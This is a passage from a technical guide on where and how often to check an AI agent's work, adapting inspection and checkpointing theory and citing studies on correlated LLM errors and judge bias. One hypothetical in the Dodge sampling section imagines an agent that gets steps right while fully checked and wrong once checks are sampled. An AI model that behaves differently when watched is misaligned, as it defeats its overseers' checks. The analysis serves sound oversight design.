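The detector that catches 95% of errors is the worst of the three. It takes five times as long to run as the one that catches 80%, but its accuracy is only about a third higher. The other two perform equally well, because the one that catches fewer errors is fast enough for the machine to run it twice as often. With the 80% detector, the machine can also work for about 145 minutes between full checks instead of 103, because the partial checks find most errors long before the next full check.

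Combining several types of detector can be slightly better than using one, but finding the best combination is computationally hard in general and seems to matter very little. In the three cases where Bautista-Gomez and colleagues found that a mixture was best, using only the detector with the highest ratio came within 0.002% of the mixture's result.

A coding agent's operator can use the ratio in the same way. Suppose a full test suite takes ten minutes and catches every error, and saving takes no time. A linter, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, takes ten seconds and catches 30% of errors, so its ratio is 0.176/0.0167, or about 10.6. A review by a model takes two minutes and catches 70%, so its ratio is 0.538/0.2, or about 2.7. Both are worth running between runs of the test suite, but the linter is the better choice if the operator uses only one. If the review took three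 minutes, its ratio would be about 1.8 and the operator should leave it out.

This comparison probably overstates the linter's effectiveness. The formula assumes that a detector has the same chance of catching an error at every check, even after missing it. This is plausible on a supercomputer, because the corruption spreads through the data and changes the detector's input. But a linter with no rule for a mistake will miss it every time.

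### When checks raise false alarms

The checkpoint law and the accuracy-to-cost ratio both leave out false alarms. The law is easy to extend to false alarms that occur independently on each attempt. If the check catches every wrong segment but also rejects a share f of right ones, the chance of passing is multiplied by 1 − f, and the expected cost becomes T(k)/(1 − f). The same k minimizes this cost. With f = 0.1, checking every four steps is still best, but its expected cost rises from 24.45 to 27.17.

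Missed errors are a bigger problem, because they turn a corrupt state into a checkpoint. Suppose the operator uses the example check from earlier sections, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, on each segment of four steps. About 4.7% of the segments it passes are wrong, and the chance that the 16-step chain ends in a wrong result is 17.6%. Checking every step only lowers this to 16.7%. Both are much better than the 55% without checks, but an operator who needs a reliable result also needs a more accurate check, at least where the agent saves a checkpoint.

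In *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors*, Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2016) extended their earlier model and proved that when errors are rare enough, the best policy leaves out any partial check whose false-positive rate is fixed above zero. As errors become rarer, the other overheads shrink towards zero, but a check that flags 5% of correct work still makes the machine redo about 5% of the work before it.

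The opposite holds for warnings that come before a failure. In *Impact of fault prediction on checkpointing strategies*, Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2012) considered a program that predicts crashes, so that the machine can save its state just before they happen. A false alarm then leads to only one unnecessary save. For a given interval between regular saves, they found that the machine should act on all warnings or none, because the expected waste is linear in the share it acts on. Acting on them is worthwhile if the share of correct warnings exceeds twice the time a save takes divided by the interval. For Young's mainframe, with 15-second saves every 21 minutes, this threshold is only 2.4%. Predicting more of the failures therefore matters more than avoiding false alarms. An agent's operator could likewise save the state before any step that looks risky, even if most of those steps turn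 out to be fine.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how much work it throws away. In the 2016 model, any flag sends the machine back to the last checkpoint. An agent can instead check each step as soon as it finishes, redo only that step if it is flagged, and keep full checks for whole segments. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 1,020 steps and an error rate of 5%. The single-step check takes as much work as 0.2 steps, misses 1% of wrong steps and flags 5% of right ones. The full check takes as much work as 2 steps and is never wrong.

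| Policy | Cost per step of the run |
|---|---|
| Full check every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1.63 |
| One cheap check on every step, full check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

The second policy requires two light checks per step to keep the chance of a wrong final result below 5%, assuming their errors are independent. The third policy takes less work and always ends with a right result. Its light check removes nearly all errors before they can spread, so the agent can go ten times as long between full checks, and it loses only one step to each false alarm instead of a whole segment.

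## Stages that differ along a chain: where to check

Zhao and colleagues' checkpoint law gives one interval for the whole run because they assume that every step is equally likely to go wrong. In real runs, the chance of failure usually varies between steps. An agent may almost never fail while reading files, then fail often while editing unfamiliar code. Near the end, it may take a step that can't be undone, such as sending a payment. The operator therefore has to choose where to put the checks as well as how many to run.

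### Checking more often where failures are likelier

Reliability engineers faced this problem with equipment that can fail unnoticed. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter, gives standby generators and missiles in storage as examples. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the best schedule of checks in 1963. In their model, each check costs K, a failure costs d per hour until the next check finds it, and the chance of failure changes with the equipment's age. Their method calculates each interval from the one before, but the user has to find the first by trial and error. If the first interval is too long, later intervals start to grow, and if it is too short, they eventually become negative.

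Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, avoided this search by describing the checks by their density n, the number of checks per hour at a given age. The failure rate at that age is h per hour.

- Checks cost nK per hour.
- The next check comes 1/n hours after the last, so a failure goes unnoticed for 1/(2n) hours on average.
- Unnoticed failures therefore cost hd/(2n) per hour.
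- The sum, nK + hd/(2n), is lowest when K = hd/(2n²), which gives n = √(hd/(2K)).

The density of checks should therefore rise with the square root of the failure rate h. If failures become four times as likely, the operator should check twice as often. When h is constant, the checks are evenly spaced at intervals of √(2K/(hd)), which has the same form as Young's rule for how often to save a long computation.

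The approximation is good even when checks are fairly far apart. In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) compared schedules for a system that lasts 200 hours on average and becomes more likely to fail as it ages, with K = 20 and d = 1. The best schedule starts with checks after about 123, 200, 270 and 337 hours. A schedule based on the density starts with checks at 114, 195, 271 and 344 hours and costs only about 0.5% more. The best fixed interval, about 88 hours, costs roughly 4% more than the density schedule. Varying the interval saves little here because the failure rate changes gradually and most failures happen after it has stopped rising steeply.

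### The square-root rule for an agent

For an agent's chain, the matching rule is the square-root approximation to the checkpoint law. If a check takes as much work as c steps, the rule gives √(p/c) checks per step and an overhead (checks plus rework) of about 2√(cp) per step.

Suppose a tenth of the steps have an error rate of 0.19, the rest have an error rate of 0.01, and c = 1.

| Steps | Error rate | Steps between checks | Overhead per step |
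|---|---|---|---|
| Safer 90% | 0.01 | 10 | 0.200 |
| Riskier 10% | 0.19 | 2.3 | 0.872 |
| All, with the square-root rule | 0.028 on average | | 0.267 |
| All, with the best even spacing | 0.028 on average | 6.0 | 0.335 |

The square-root rule lowers the overhead by 20%. The riskier steps are 19 times as likely to go wrong but get only 4.4 times as many checks per step. Making the checks proportional to the error rate would put 19 times as many on the riskier steps. In this model, that gives exactly the same overhead as even spacing, because the extra checks on the risky steps cancel out the savings from better placement.

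These figures rest on several approximations. The formula treats the number of checks as continuous, ignores the chance that a redone segment fails again, and assumes that the error rate changes little between one check and the next. It also assumes that the check is perfect and that the operator knows the error rates. (Keller gives a separate solution for an unknown failure probability, which minimizes the worst-case cost.)

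The second approximation is less reliable at an error rate as high as 0.19, so the calculation needs repeating with the exact checkpoint law. In a chain of 100 steps where steps 41 to 50 are the risky ones, checking every two steps in the risky stretch and every ten elsewhere takes the equivalent of 132.3 steps, including the work itself. The best even spacing, every four steps, takes 145.5. Targeting reduces the overhead by 29%, but the total by only 9%.

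If the risky steps are scattered, one in every ten, rather than grouped together, it is best to check just before and just after each one, so that a failure there wastes only one step of work. This takes as many checks as the best even spacing, which is one every five steps, but lowers the overhead by 15%.

### The probability that the work is already wrong

A perfect check leaves no doubt about the work before it. After an imperfect one, some earlier error may remain, and the operator has to carry that possibility forward. Let m be the probability that the work so far contains an error. It changes in two ways:

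- A new step raises it to m + (1 − m)p.
- A passed check lowers it to m(1 − t) / (m(1 − t) + (1 − m)(1 − f)).

With the example check (t = 0.8, f = 0.1), a pass lowers m from 10% to about 2.4%. A flag would have raised it to 47%. If the next step has an error rate of 5%, m rises from 2.4% to 7.3%. The operator doesn't need to remember the earlier checks, because m already reflects their results.

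This residual doubt affects the schedule even when the failure rate is constant. Kaio and Osaki give an example of such a system, in which checks miss one failure in ten but never raise false alarms. The first check should come after 15.1 hours and later ones every 13.4 hours, because the system certainly works at the start, but after a passed check there is a small chance that it has already failed.

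*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models how often work is wrong as it passes along a chain of agents. Each agent introduces an error with probability p, and a check catches a share of the errors inherited from earlier agents. With p = 10% and no checks, the work is wrong 41% of the time after five stages and 93% of the time after 25. With a check at every stage, the error rate levels off at about 36% if each check catches 20% of inherited errors, and at about 16% if each catches 60%. Even checks that caught every inherited error would leave the rate at 10%, because in this model a check can't correct the latest agent's own mistake. These results come from equations and simulations, not from measurements of real pipelines.

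### Working backwards from the end

Dynamic programming uses m to decide where to check. It starts with the last decision and finds the cheaper option for every possible value of m. With those costs known, it does the same for the decision before, and so on back to the start. At each point, the operator compares two totals:

- **Continue:** the expected cost from the next stage onwards, with m raised by that stage's error rate.
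- **Check:** K, plus the expected cost of rework after a flag, plus the expected cost from there onwards with m updated for the result.

A check can therefore be a bad choice now because a better opportunity is coming, which the single-step rule can't take into account.

Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, analyzed a production line with imperfect inspection in this way. They proved that the lowest expected cost at each stage, plotted against the state, is concave and made up of straight segments. The same holds for an agent's chain because any fixed plan has one expected cost if the work is right and another if it is wrong, so its average cost is a straight line in m. The operator picks the plan with the lowest line at each value of m, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines is concave.

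The best policy at each stage usually has a single threshold, with a check only when m is above it, but Eppen and Hurst found that this doesn't always hold. A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose the operator can run a quick check now that costs 1, catches 80% of errors and never raises a false alarm, and a perfect check at the end that costs 3. Rework costs 5 at either point, an uncaught error costs 100, and no new errors can arise between the checks.

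| Probability that the work is wrong (m) | Best plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.3% | No check | 100m |
| 1.3% to 10.5% | Quick check only | 1 + 24m |
| 10.5% to 41.7% | Perfect check only | 3 + 5m |
| Above 41.7% | Quick check, then the perfect check if the work passes | 4 + 2.6m |

As m rises, the operator should start running the quick check, stop, and then start again. In the third row, the perfect check is worth running anyway, which makes the quick one redundant. In the last row, the quick check finds so many errors that the operator often doesn't need to run the perfect one.

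Such cases may be uncommon. Anand and Singh studied a related choice between four levels of checking, including a test whose accuracy falls when a shared tool breaks down. The best choice depends on the probability that the tool has broken. If a breakdown doesn't affect how often agents make errors, the test is either never best or best up to some probability, above which one other option is best. When they let a breakdown also raise the error rate, 9 of 500 randomly generated cases didn't follow this pattern. They chose the range of cases themselves, so this result doesn't estimate how often the pattern would fail in practice. An operator can avoid the issue by computing the best action for each value of m instead of assuming a threshold.

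### A three-stage example

The calculation is simpler when checks are perfect. White proved in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) that, under certain conditions, the all-or-none result holds at each stage of a production line. The only decision left is which stages to check. Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, treated this as a search for the shortest route. Each possible check is a stop, and the distance between two stops is the expected cost of checking at the second if the last check was at the first. The best plan is the shortest route from start to finish.

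Suppose an agent plans a database change, writes a script for it and runs the script on a copy of the database. These stages have error rates of 1%, 10% and 2%. A perfect check costs 3. Rework always succeeds and costs 5 for each stage since the last check. An error left at the end costs 100. Without checks, the result is wrong with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 12.7%.

| Where the operator checks | Checks | Expected rework | Expected loss | Total |
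|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 12.68 | 12.68 |
| After stage one | 3 | 0.05 | 11.80 | 14.85 |
| After stage two | 3 | 1.09 | 2.00 | 6.09 |
| After stage three | 3 | 1.90 | 0 | 4.90 |
| After stages two and three | 6 | 1.19 | 0 | 7.19 |
| After every stage | 9 | 0.65 | 0 | 9.65 |

Stage two causes most of the errors, but the best place for a single check is after stage three. Waiting adds 0.81 to the expected rework, because the agent may have to redo three stages instead of two, but the check then also catches stage three's errors, which would otherwise cost 2.00. A second check after stage two would save only 0.71 in rework, so it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that.

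The best place to check depends on the loss from an error left in the final result. If that loss were less than about 41 instead of 100, checking after stage two would be better than checking at the end, because catching stage three's errors would no longer be worth the extra rework.

Trippi found in his examples that putting a check in a slightly wrong place did not change total cost very much. The same is true here of the two best single checks, whose total costs differ by 1.19. However, a check after stage one is worse than no check.

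### Steps that nobody can undo

Now suppose stage three runs the script on the live database and nobody can reverse the result. An error from any stage does its damage as soon as the script runs. A check afterwards can find the error but can't prevent the damage.

| Where the operator checks | Total if stage three is reversible | Total if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12.68 | 12.68 |
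| After stage two | 6.09 | 6.09 |
| After stage three | 4.90 | 15.68 |
| After stages two and three | 7.19 | 9.09 |
| After every stage | 9.65 | 11.55 |

The single check after stage two is now the best plan, and the check at the end, which was best before, is now the worst in the table, even though the error rates have not changed. If the agent could still fix its own stage-three mistakes afterwards, a check after stage two alone would remain best, because adding a second check would bring the total to 7.19.

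The check before an irreversible step should cover all the work since the last check. The operator can therefore compare m, the chance that this work is already wrong, with the break-even error rate for a single step. For the example check, that rate is 2.7% if redoing the unchecked work costs 10 in all. Three steps with a 1% error rate each bring m to 3.0%, which justifies a check before an irreversible fourth step, even though none of the three would be worth checking alone.

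The operator can do better still by checking the irreversible step before the agent takes it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three moments for a check: before the agent carries out any of its plan, before each action, and after the run. Checking the whole plan requires a complete plan, while checking each action also works for an agent that decides as it goes. In the database example, the agent could write out the exact command and wait for a check. If its stage-three mistakes are all visible in that command, one check covers all three stages and the expected cost returns to 4.90.

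A stage can also be the last chance to check, even if it does no harm itself. Trippi mentions a defect that is easy to test for until the product's outer casing goes on and impossible afterwards. An agent that deletes its temporary files or merges several sources into one summary may also destroy the evidence a checker would need.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) shows the harm of checking too late. It planted false figures in the work of a chain of four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three arrangements of the same automatic check.

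| Checks | Planted errors that survived | Reports free of false figures | Quality score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| After every agent | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

The late check did almost nothing because the design allowed no correction after the last agent, as with the check after an irreversible stage three. It would probably have done much better if the last agent could have revised the report, so the result isn't evidence against final checks in general. In about a third of the cases the early checks caught, the false figure disappeared but the next agent didn't replace it with the right one. This left a gap in the report and probably explains the lower quality score.

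### When a person does the checking

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, used dynamic programming to decide when an agent should pause for its user. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the final result was wrong, people usually checked the steps in order from the beginning until they found the first mistake, then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

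The model therefore includes the time to confirm a result, to search for the first error since the last confirmed step, and to redo the work from there. Each step can have its own error rate. In one simulated task of 16 steps, the first five had an error rate of 10%, the next four 25% and the last seven 5%. The best schedule had checks closer together in the middle group, consistent with the square-root rule. When every step had the same error rate, the model's schedule had checks at nearly every step if that rate was 30% or more, and only at the end if it was 1%.

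They then tested the schedules on 48 people, using simulated agents on tasks of 8, 12 and 16 steps. Compared with a single confirmation at the end, the schedules cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because there were fewer steps to review.

| Position of the error | Change in total time |
|---|---|
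| Early | About −29% |
| Middle | About −2% |
| Late | +4.5% |

An early error wastes the most time when nobody notices it until the end. But every run that Zhou and colleagues compared contained an error. At the error rates in the model, about a third of runs would have none, and in those the extra confirmations would only add time. The benefit in ordinary use could therefore be smaller, although runs with several errors would tend to increase it.

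The study also doesn't test whether targeting risky steps helps, because it assumes the same error rate for every step within a task. In simulations of these tasks, the model's schedule did only slightly better than the best random one. With steps so alike, most of the benefit comes from running about the right number of checks.

Time is the only loss in the model, so a deleted file counts the same as any other mistake that takes as long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other losses and requiring confirmation before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. If the operator can estimate the loss even roughly, the calculation with m will usually justify such a check anyway. A fixed requirement is useful when the loss is very large and the operator can only guess the error rate.

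### A test in a circuit-board factory

Few of these models have been applied to a real production line. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, applied one at a Hewlett-Packard factory that made about 50 types of circuit board. Every board went through three tests, which covered its individual components, its overall function, and the finished product. Inspection made up about half of the total manufacturing cost, and the managers vaguely sensed that they were testing too much.

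Chevalier and Wein's dynamic program tracks the expected number of defects of each type, which plays the role of m. Later tests can find subtler defects, but faults found later take more effort to diagnose and repair. They calculated the cost of all eight combinations of tests for three representative types of board.

| Board type | Existing tests | Best combination | Reduction in expected inspection cost |
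|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | Components and finished product | 20% |
| 2 | All three | Board function only | 23% |
| 3 | All three | Board function and finished product | 6.5% |

No type needed all three tests, and no single combination was best for every type. The paper's conclusion gives the savings as 10% to 20%, which doesn't match these figures. Both sets of savings are calculated. The engineers believed they had saved a significant amount after changing their tests, but they couldn't separate the model's effect from that of other changes.

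The model changed how the factory tested its boards. Managers had been inclined to rely more on the component test and drop the functional one. After using the model on new boards, they instead dropped the component test for some of those boards. About 55% of the components this test rejected were good, so much of the resulting repair effort was wasted.

Chevalier and Wein wanted to optimize the pass marks for all the tests together, but they didn't have the data. The factory had always run every test, so its records couldn't show how many defects would reach a later test if the factory skipped an earlier one. They had to assume that the number of defects a test missed would grow in proportion to the number that reached it. An operator who has always checked every step of an agent's work has the same trouble predicting the effect of fewer checks.

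The most useful result may have come from checking how well the tests measured. Engineers measured 79 components on each of ten boards, ten times on each of three machines. For all four inductors, the measurement error varied more than the components did, so the test couldn't separate good ones from bad. Such a test isn't worth running at any point in the chain. The factory used the model for about two years, until its products had changed too much for the model to fit and nobody there could update it.

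## Correlated errors and correlated checks

The chain calculations let an error spread to later steps, but they treat each new mistake, and each miss by a check, as independent. In practice, both often come in groups. When an agent's errors cluster in certain runs, checking becomes more valuable because a few checks can show which runs need more. Checking becomes less valuable when several checks miss the same errors, since a second or third check then adds little to the first.

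### Mood's theorem

Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that if every item in a lot has the same known probability of being defective, independently of the others, the number of defects in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. Checking a sample then doesn't help predict how many defects are in the rest.

When errors are independent and p is known, finding errors in some steps doesn't change how many the operator should expect in the others, even in a run of fixed length. Suppose the operator checks 10 of the example agent's 50 steps and finds two errors, when the expected number is 0.5. The operator should still expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 errors in the other 40 steps. If the run had a fixed number of errors, finding two would leave fewer for those steps. But finding two in ten steps also makes it more likely that the run has more errors than usual, and the two effects cancel exactly.

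Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, proves the theorem in reply to two writers who had taken it to mean that a buyer learns nothing about a lot from a sample. The buyer does learn something, because the lot includes the sample. In the example, the expected number of errors in the whole run rises from 2.5 to 4. But if the factory replaces the defective items it finds with tested good ones, the only defects left are among the untested items, and the sample gives no information about those. Likewise, when an operator has the agent redo every flagged step, the checked steps give no information about errors in the unchecked ones.

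The theorem does not count against control charts, because it assumes that p is fixed and known, while a chart is used to test whether p has changed. Puntel (1995) overlooks this difference in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, objecting that the theorem should count as much against charts as against sampling plans because charts rely on samples too.

That assumption often fails in factories. Hald's *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* (1978) reports from experience that in most records of lot quality, the defect rate itself varies from lot to lot. Outliers also occur when the process has gone out of control.

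An operator with records of fully checked runs can test whether errors are independent with a constant probability p by counting the errors in each run. If they are, the variance of these counts is about np(1 − p) for runs of n steps. A much larger variance means that errors cluster in some runs, so checking part of a run helps predict errors in the rest.

### A few checks to find the bad runs

Suppose nine runs in ten have an error rate of 1% and one in ten has a rate of 30%, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task. The operator can't tell them apart in advance. Each run has 50 steps, a perfect check costs K = 1, and each error caught saves 25, so the break-even error rate is 4%.

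The average error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, just below the break-even rate. Checking all 50 steps therefore loses 50 × (1 − 0.039 × 25) = 1.25 per run. Checking none loses nothing, so an operator with only these two choices should check nothing.

A better plan is to check five steps and continue with the other 45 only if at least one of the five is wrong.

- In a run with a 1% error rate, the first five checks lose 3.75. The operator continues in 4.9% of these runs, at a further loss of 33.75 each time. The average loss is 5.40.
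- In a run with a 30% error rate, the first five checks gain 32.50. The operator continues in 83% of these runs and gains another 292.50 each time. The average gain is 275.84.
- Weighting the two by 0.9 and 0.1 gives an average gain of about 22.7 per run.

An operator who always knew which runs were bad would gain 32.5, so five checks achieve about 70% of the possible gain. Their results help the operator decide how to treat the whole run. The expected error rate of the remaining steps is about 20% if the checks find an error, which is above the 4% break-even rate, and about 1.6% if they find none, which is below it.

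If every step in every run had an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, the average would be the same, but the five checks would lose about 0.13. Continuing after an error would lose another 0.20 on average, because each remaining step would still have a 3.9% chance of being wrong.

| Steps checked before deciding | Gain per run if errors cluster | Gain per run if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
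| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22.7 | −0.33 |
| 7 | 23.5 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 22.4 | −0.58 |
| 20 | 15.3 | −0.91 |
| 50 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

Seven checks are best, but any number from four to ten comes within 10% of the maximum. Hald found a similar tolerance in one class of factory plans, where a sample between half and twice the ideal size kept at least 88% of the efficiency. The operator can choose a reasonable sample without knowing exactly how common the bad runs are.

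The example relies on bad runs being bad from the start. If an agent works well for 20 steps and then loses track of its instructions, five checks at the beginning will find nothing.

### Switching between full and partial checking

In 1943, Harold Dodge published an inspection plan for continuous production whose quality may worsen at any time. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes its rules. The inspector checks every unit until a set number, i, are good in a row, and then checks only a fraction x of the units. If one of these sampled units is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every unit.

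At a constant error rate p, the long-run share of steps this plan checks is x / (x + (1 − x)(1 − p)^i). The table uses i = 20 and x = 0.1, with perfect checks and rework that always succeeds.

| Error rate | Share of steps checked | Steps still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 0.9% |
| 3.9% | 20% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 48% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 99% | 0.2% |

The plan checks few steps while the agent is doing well and nearly all of them when it is doing badly, and the operator never has to estimate p. Suppose the error rate is 1% for nine-tenths of a long stream of work and 30% for the rest, in stretches of many hundreds of steps. With the same costs as before, the plan gains about 28 per 50 steps, out of a possible 32.5. It does worse when the stretches are short, because after a rise to 30% the operator takes about 33 steps on average to catch the first error. That is most of a 50-step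 run, so the plan is better suited to an agent that handles a steady flow of similar tasks than to a single run.

If p never changes, Mood's theorem implies that the steps this plan checks are no better chosen than a random sample.

Dodge designed the plan to guarantee a limit on the average share of defective items that get through. With the settings in the table, this limit is about 5.2%, reached when p is close to 10%. His proof assumed a constant, independent p. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a limit still exists without this assumption, but it can be much higher. For example, an agent might get every step right while the operator checks everything, and every step wrong as soon as the operator starts sampling. On average, nine wrong steps pass before one is checked, and then 20 right ones follow, so 9 of every 30 steps stay wrong.

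### Halving searches

Errors cluster most strongly when a process fails once and never recovers. An agent might switch to the wrong version of a file at step 18 and so get every later step wrong. In *A Dichotomous Search for a Geometric Random Variable*, Hassin (1984) studied how to find the moment of such a failure with the fewest observations when the chance of failing is the same in each period. A 1996 paper by He, Gerchak and Grosfeld-Nir examined the best order of inspection when the failure rate is constant.

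With a perfect check, the operator should start with the last step of the 50-step run. If it is right, so are all the steps before it, and no more checks are needed. If it is wrong, the operator checks a step near the middle. If that step is right, the first error came later; otherwise, it came at that step or earlier. Each check after the first can roughly halve the range, so six more are enough to find the first wrong step, for a total of seven.

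By comparison, an operator who checks each step in order until the first wrong one needs 18.5 checks on average if the agent has a 5% chance of failing at each step. At that rate, early failures are also more likely than late ones. After step 50, the operator should therefore first check a step well before the midpoint, since half of all failures happen by about step 12.

This saving depends on the agent not recovering from its mistakes. If it can get step 18 wrong and step 19 right, a correct step 50 shows very little about the steps before it. The search also depends on an accurate check. The example check misses 20% of wrong steps, so in one of every five failed runs it would pass step 50 and the operator would accept all the spoiled work. Checking the last three steps instead of one would lower this share to 0.8% if the misses were independent.

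### Repeating a check

That 0.8% comes from a rule under which the operator runs several checks on the same step and has the agent redo the step if any check flags it. Each check catches a share t of wrong steps.

- One check misses 1 − t of the errors.
- If misses are independent, a second check also misses a share 1 − t of whatever the first one missed.
- So n checks together miss (1 − t)^n of the errors. With t = 0.8, this is 20%, 4% and 0.8% for one, two and three checks.

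Now suppose that a share b of errors is invisible to every check, for example because all the checkers have the same outdated idea of how a software library works. For each check still to catch 80% of errors overall, it has to catch t/(1 − b) of the visible ones. The share that n checks miss becomes:

b + (1 − b)(1 − t/(1 − b))^n

With b = 0.1, each check catches 89% of the visible errors. The values in the false-alarm column hold if f = 0.1 and false alarms are independent.

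| Checks | Right steps flagged | Errors missed if misses are independent | Errors missed if a tenth are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 65% | Almost none | 10.0% |

Adding more checks keeps raising false alarms but can never bring the last column below 10%. An operator who tested each checker separately would find the same t in both cases and would not see the difference.

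At the running example's costs, a second check isn't worthwhile even if it is independent, because a step that has passed once has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, below the break-even rate of 2.7%. With L = 1,000, more checks can be worthwhile. The operator runs each further check only on steps that have passed the earlier ones.

| | Net gain if misses are independent | Net gain if a tenth are invisible |
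|---|---|---|
| First check | 37.65 | 37.65 |
| Second check | 6.20 | 2.68 |
| Third check | 0.04 | −1.06 |
| Best total | 43.89 | 40.33 |

Redoing every step without a check gains 40.00. So if a tenth of errors are invisible, repeated checking loses nearly all of its advantage over redoing the work.

The third check loses money in the right-hand column even though a step that has passed twice still has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, well above the usual break-even rate of 0.25% for this error cost. Most of the remaining errors are invisible, so the third check would catch only about 9% of what is left. With t = 0.09, the break-even rate rises to about 2.2%. After each pass, the operator needs to update both the chance of an error and the check's chance of finding it.

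### When a gate and a check miss the same errors

Repeated checks catch an error if any one of them flags it. With a gate, an error is caught only if the gate selects the step and the check then flags it. Shared blind spots make repeated checks catch fewer errors, but they have the reverse effect with a gate, because the operator loses nothing when the gate skips an error the check would have missed anyway.

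The gate from earlier sections flags 20% of steps at no cost and has a capture rate of 70%. When it is paired with the example check at p = 5% and L = 100, the overlap between the gate's misses and the check's misses can vary even if these rates stay fixed.

| How the misses overlap | Errors caught | Net gain per step |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 50% | 1.89 |
| Independent | 56% | 2.16 |
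| A tenth of errors invisible to both | 62% | 2.44 |
| The check catches every error the gate selects | 70% | 2.79 |
| No gate, every step checked | 80% | 1.65 |

The gate is better than full checking in every row, so this operator doesn't need to know the overlap. With L = 1,000, full checking is better than the gate in every case, because it gains 37.65 and the gate gains 34.29 at the best overlap.

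Shared misses do distort the operator's records, because errors that neither the gate nor the check can detect are never counted. If the only known errors are the ones the check has found, the gate in the third row seems to capture 62/80, or 78%, of errors instead of 70%.

Correlated errors also limit what an expensive check can add to a cheap one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared cheap models built to make decisions with language models that graded the same work. The language models repeated nearly all of one cheap model's confident errors, even at a high effort setting. Sending the uncertain cases to the language models improved the results only slightly. The study can't show whether the shared errors came from shared training or from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters.

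### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many checkers work out their own answer to a step and compare it with the agent's. Such a checker misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer as the agent, so the useful measurement is how often two models' answers match when both are wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two large sets of multiple-choice results.

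| Source of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Suppose a checker also fails on half of the steps the agent gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the checker misses 30% of the agent's errors. If they matched only at the chance rate of one third, it would miss 17%.

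Using a checker from another company helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often in the first dataset and 2 points more often in the second. Accuracy mattered more in the second. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after controlling for company and, where known, architecture. When one model graded another against its own answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared errors as correct.

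Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the paper's measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

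They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 other models without seeing the solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The evidence is correlational, since nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge while keeping its abilities the same.

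Some of the agreement comes from the tests themselves. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a widely used test that all 37 models it tested got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. In some cases the models agreed because the question was faulty. A tempting wrong option in a multiple-choice question also steers models towards the same error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

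Joint failures are also common in open-ended work, which has no such options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested pools of up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counted the questions that every model got wrong.

| Task | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 5.2% |
| Hard programming problems | 63 | 7.9% |
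| Graduate-level science, written answers | 79 | 12.7% |
| The same science questions, multiple choice | 79 | 0% |

The last two rows show how much the format matters. In a large pool, at least one model is likely to guess a multiple-choice answer correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide blind spots that would affect an agent's work. The counts are small, with only 17 mathematics problems and five programming problems that no model solved.

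Chen also proves that the correlation between pairs of models can't determine how often three or more fail together. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2% of the mathematics problems, less than half the true figure. Chen explains this gap with a statistical model that has the same structure as the repeated-check formula, in which some questions are too hard for every model and errors on the rest are independent. An operator planning to use several checkers should therefore count the errors that all of them miss, rather than rely on an average correlation.

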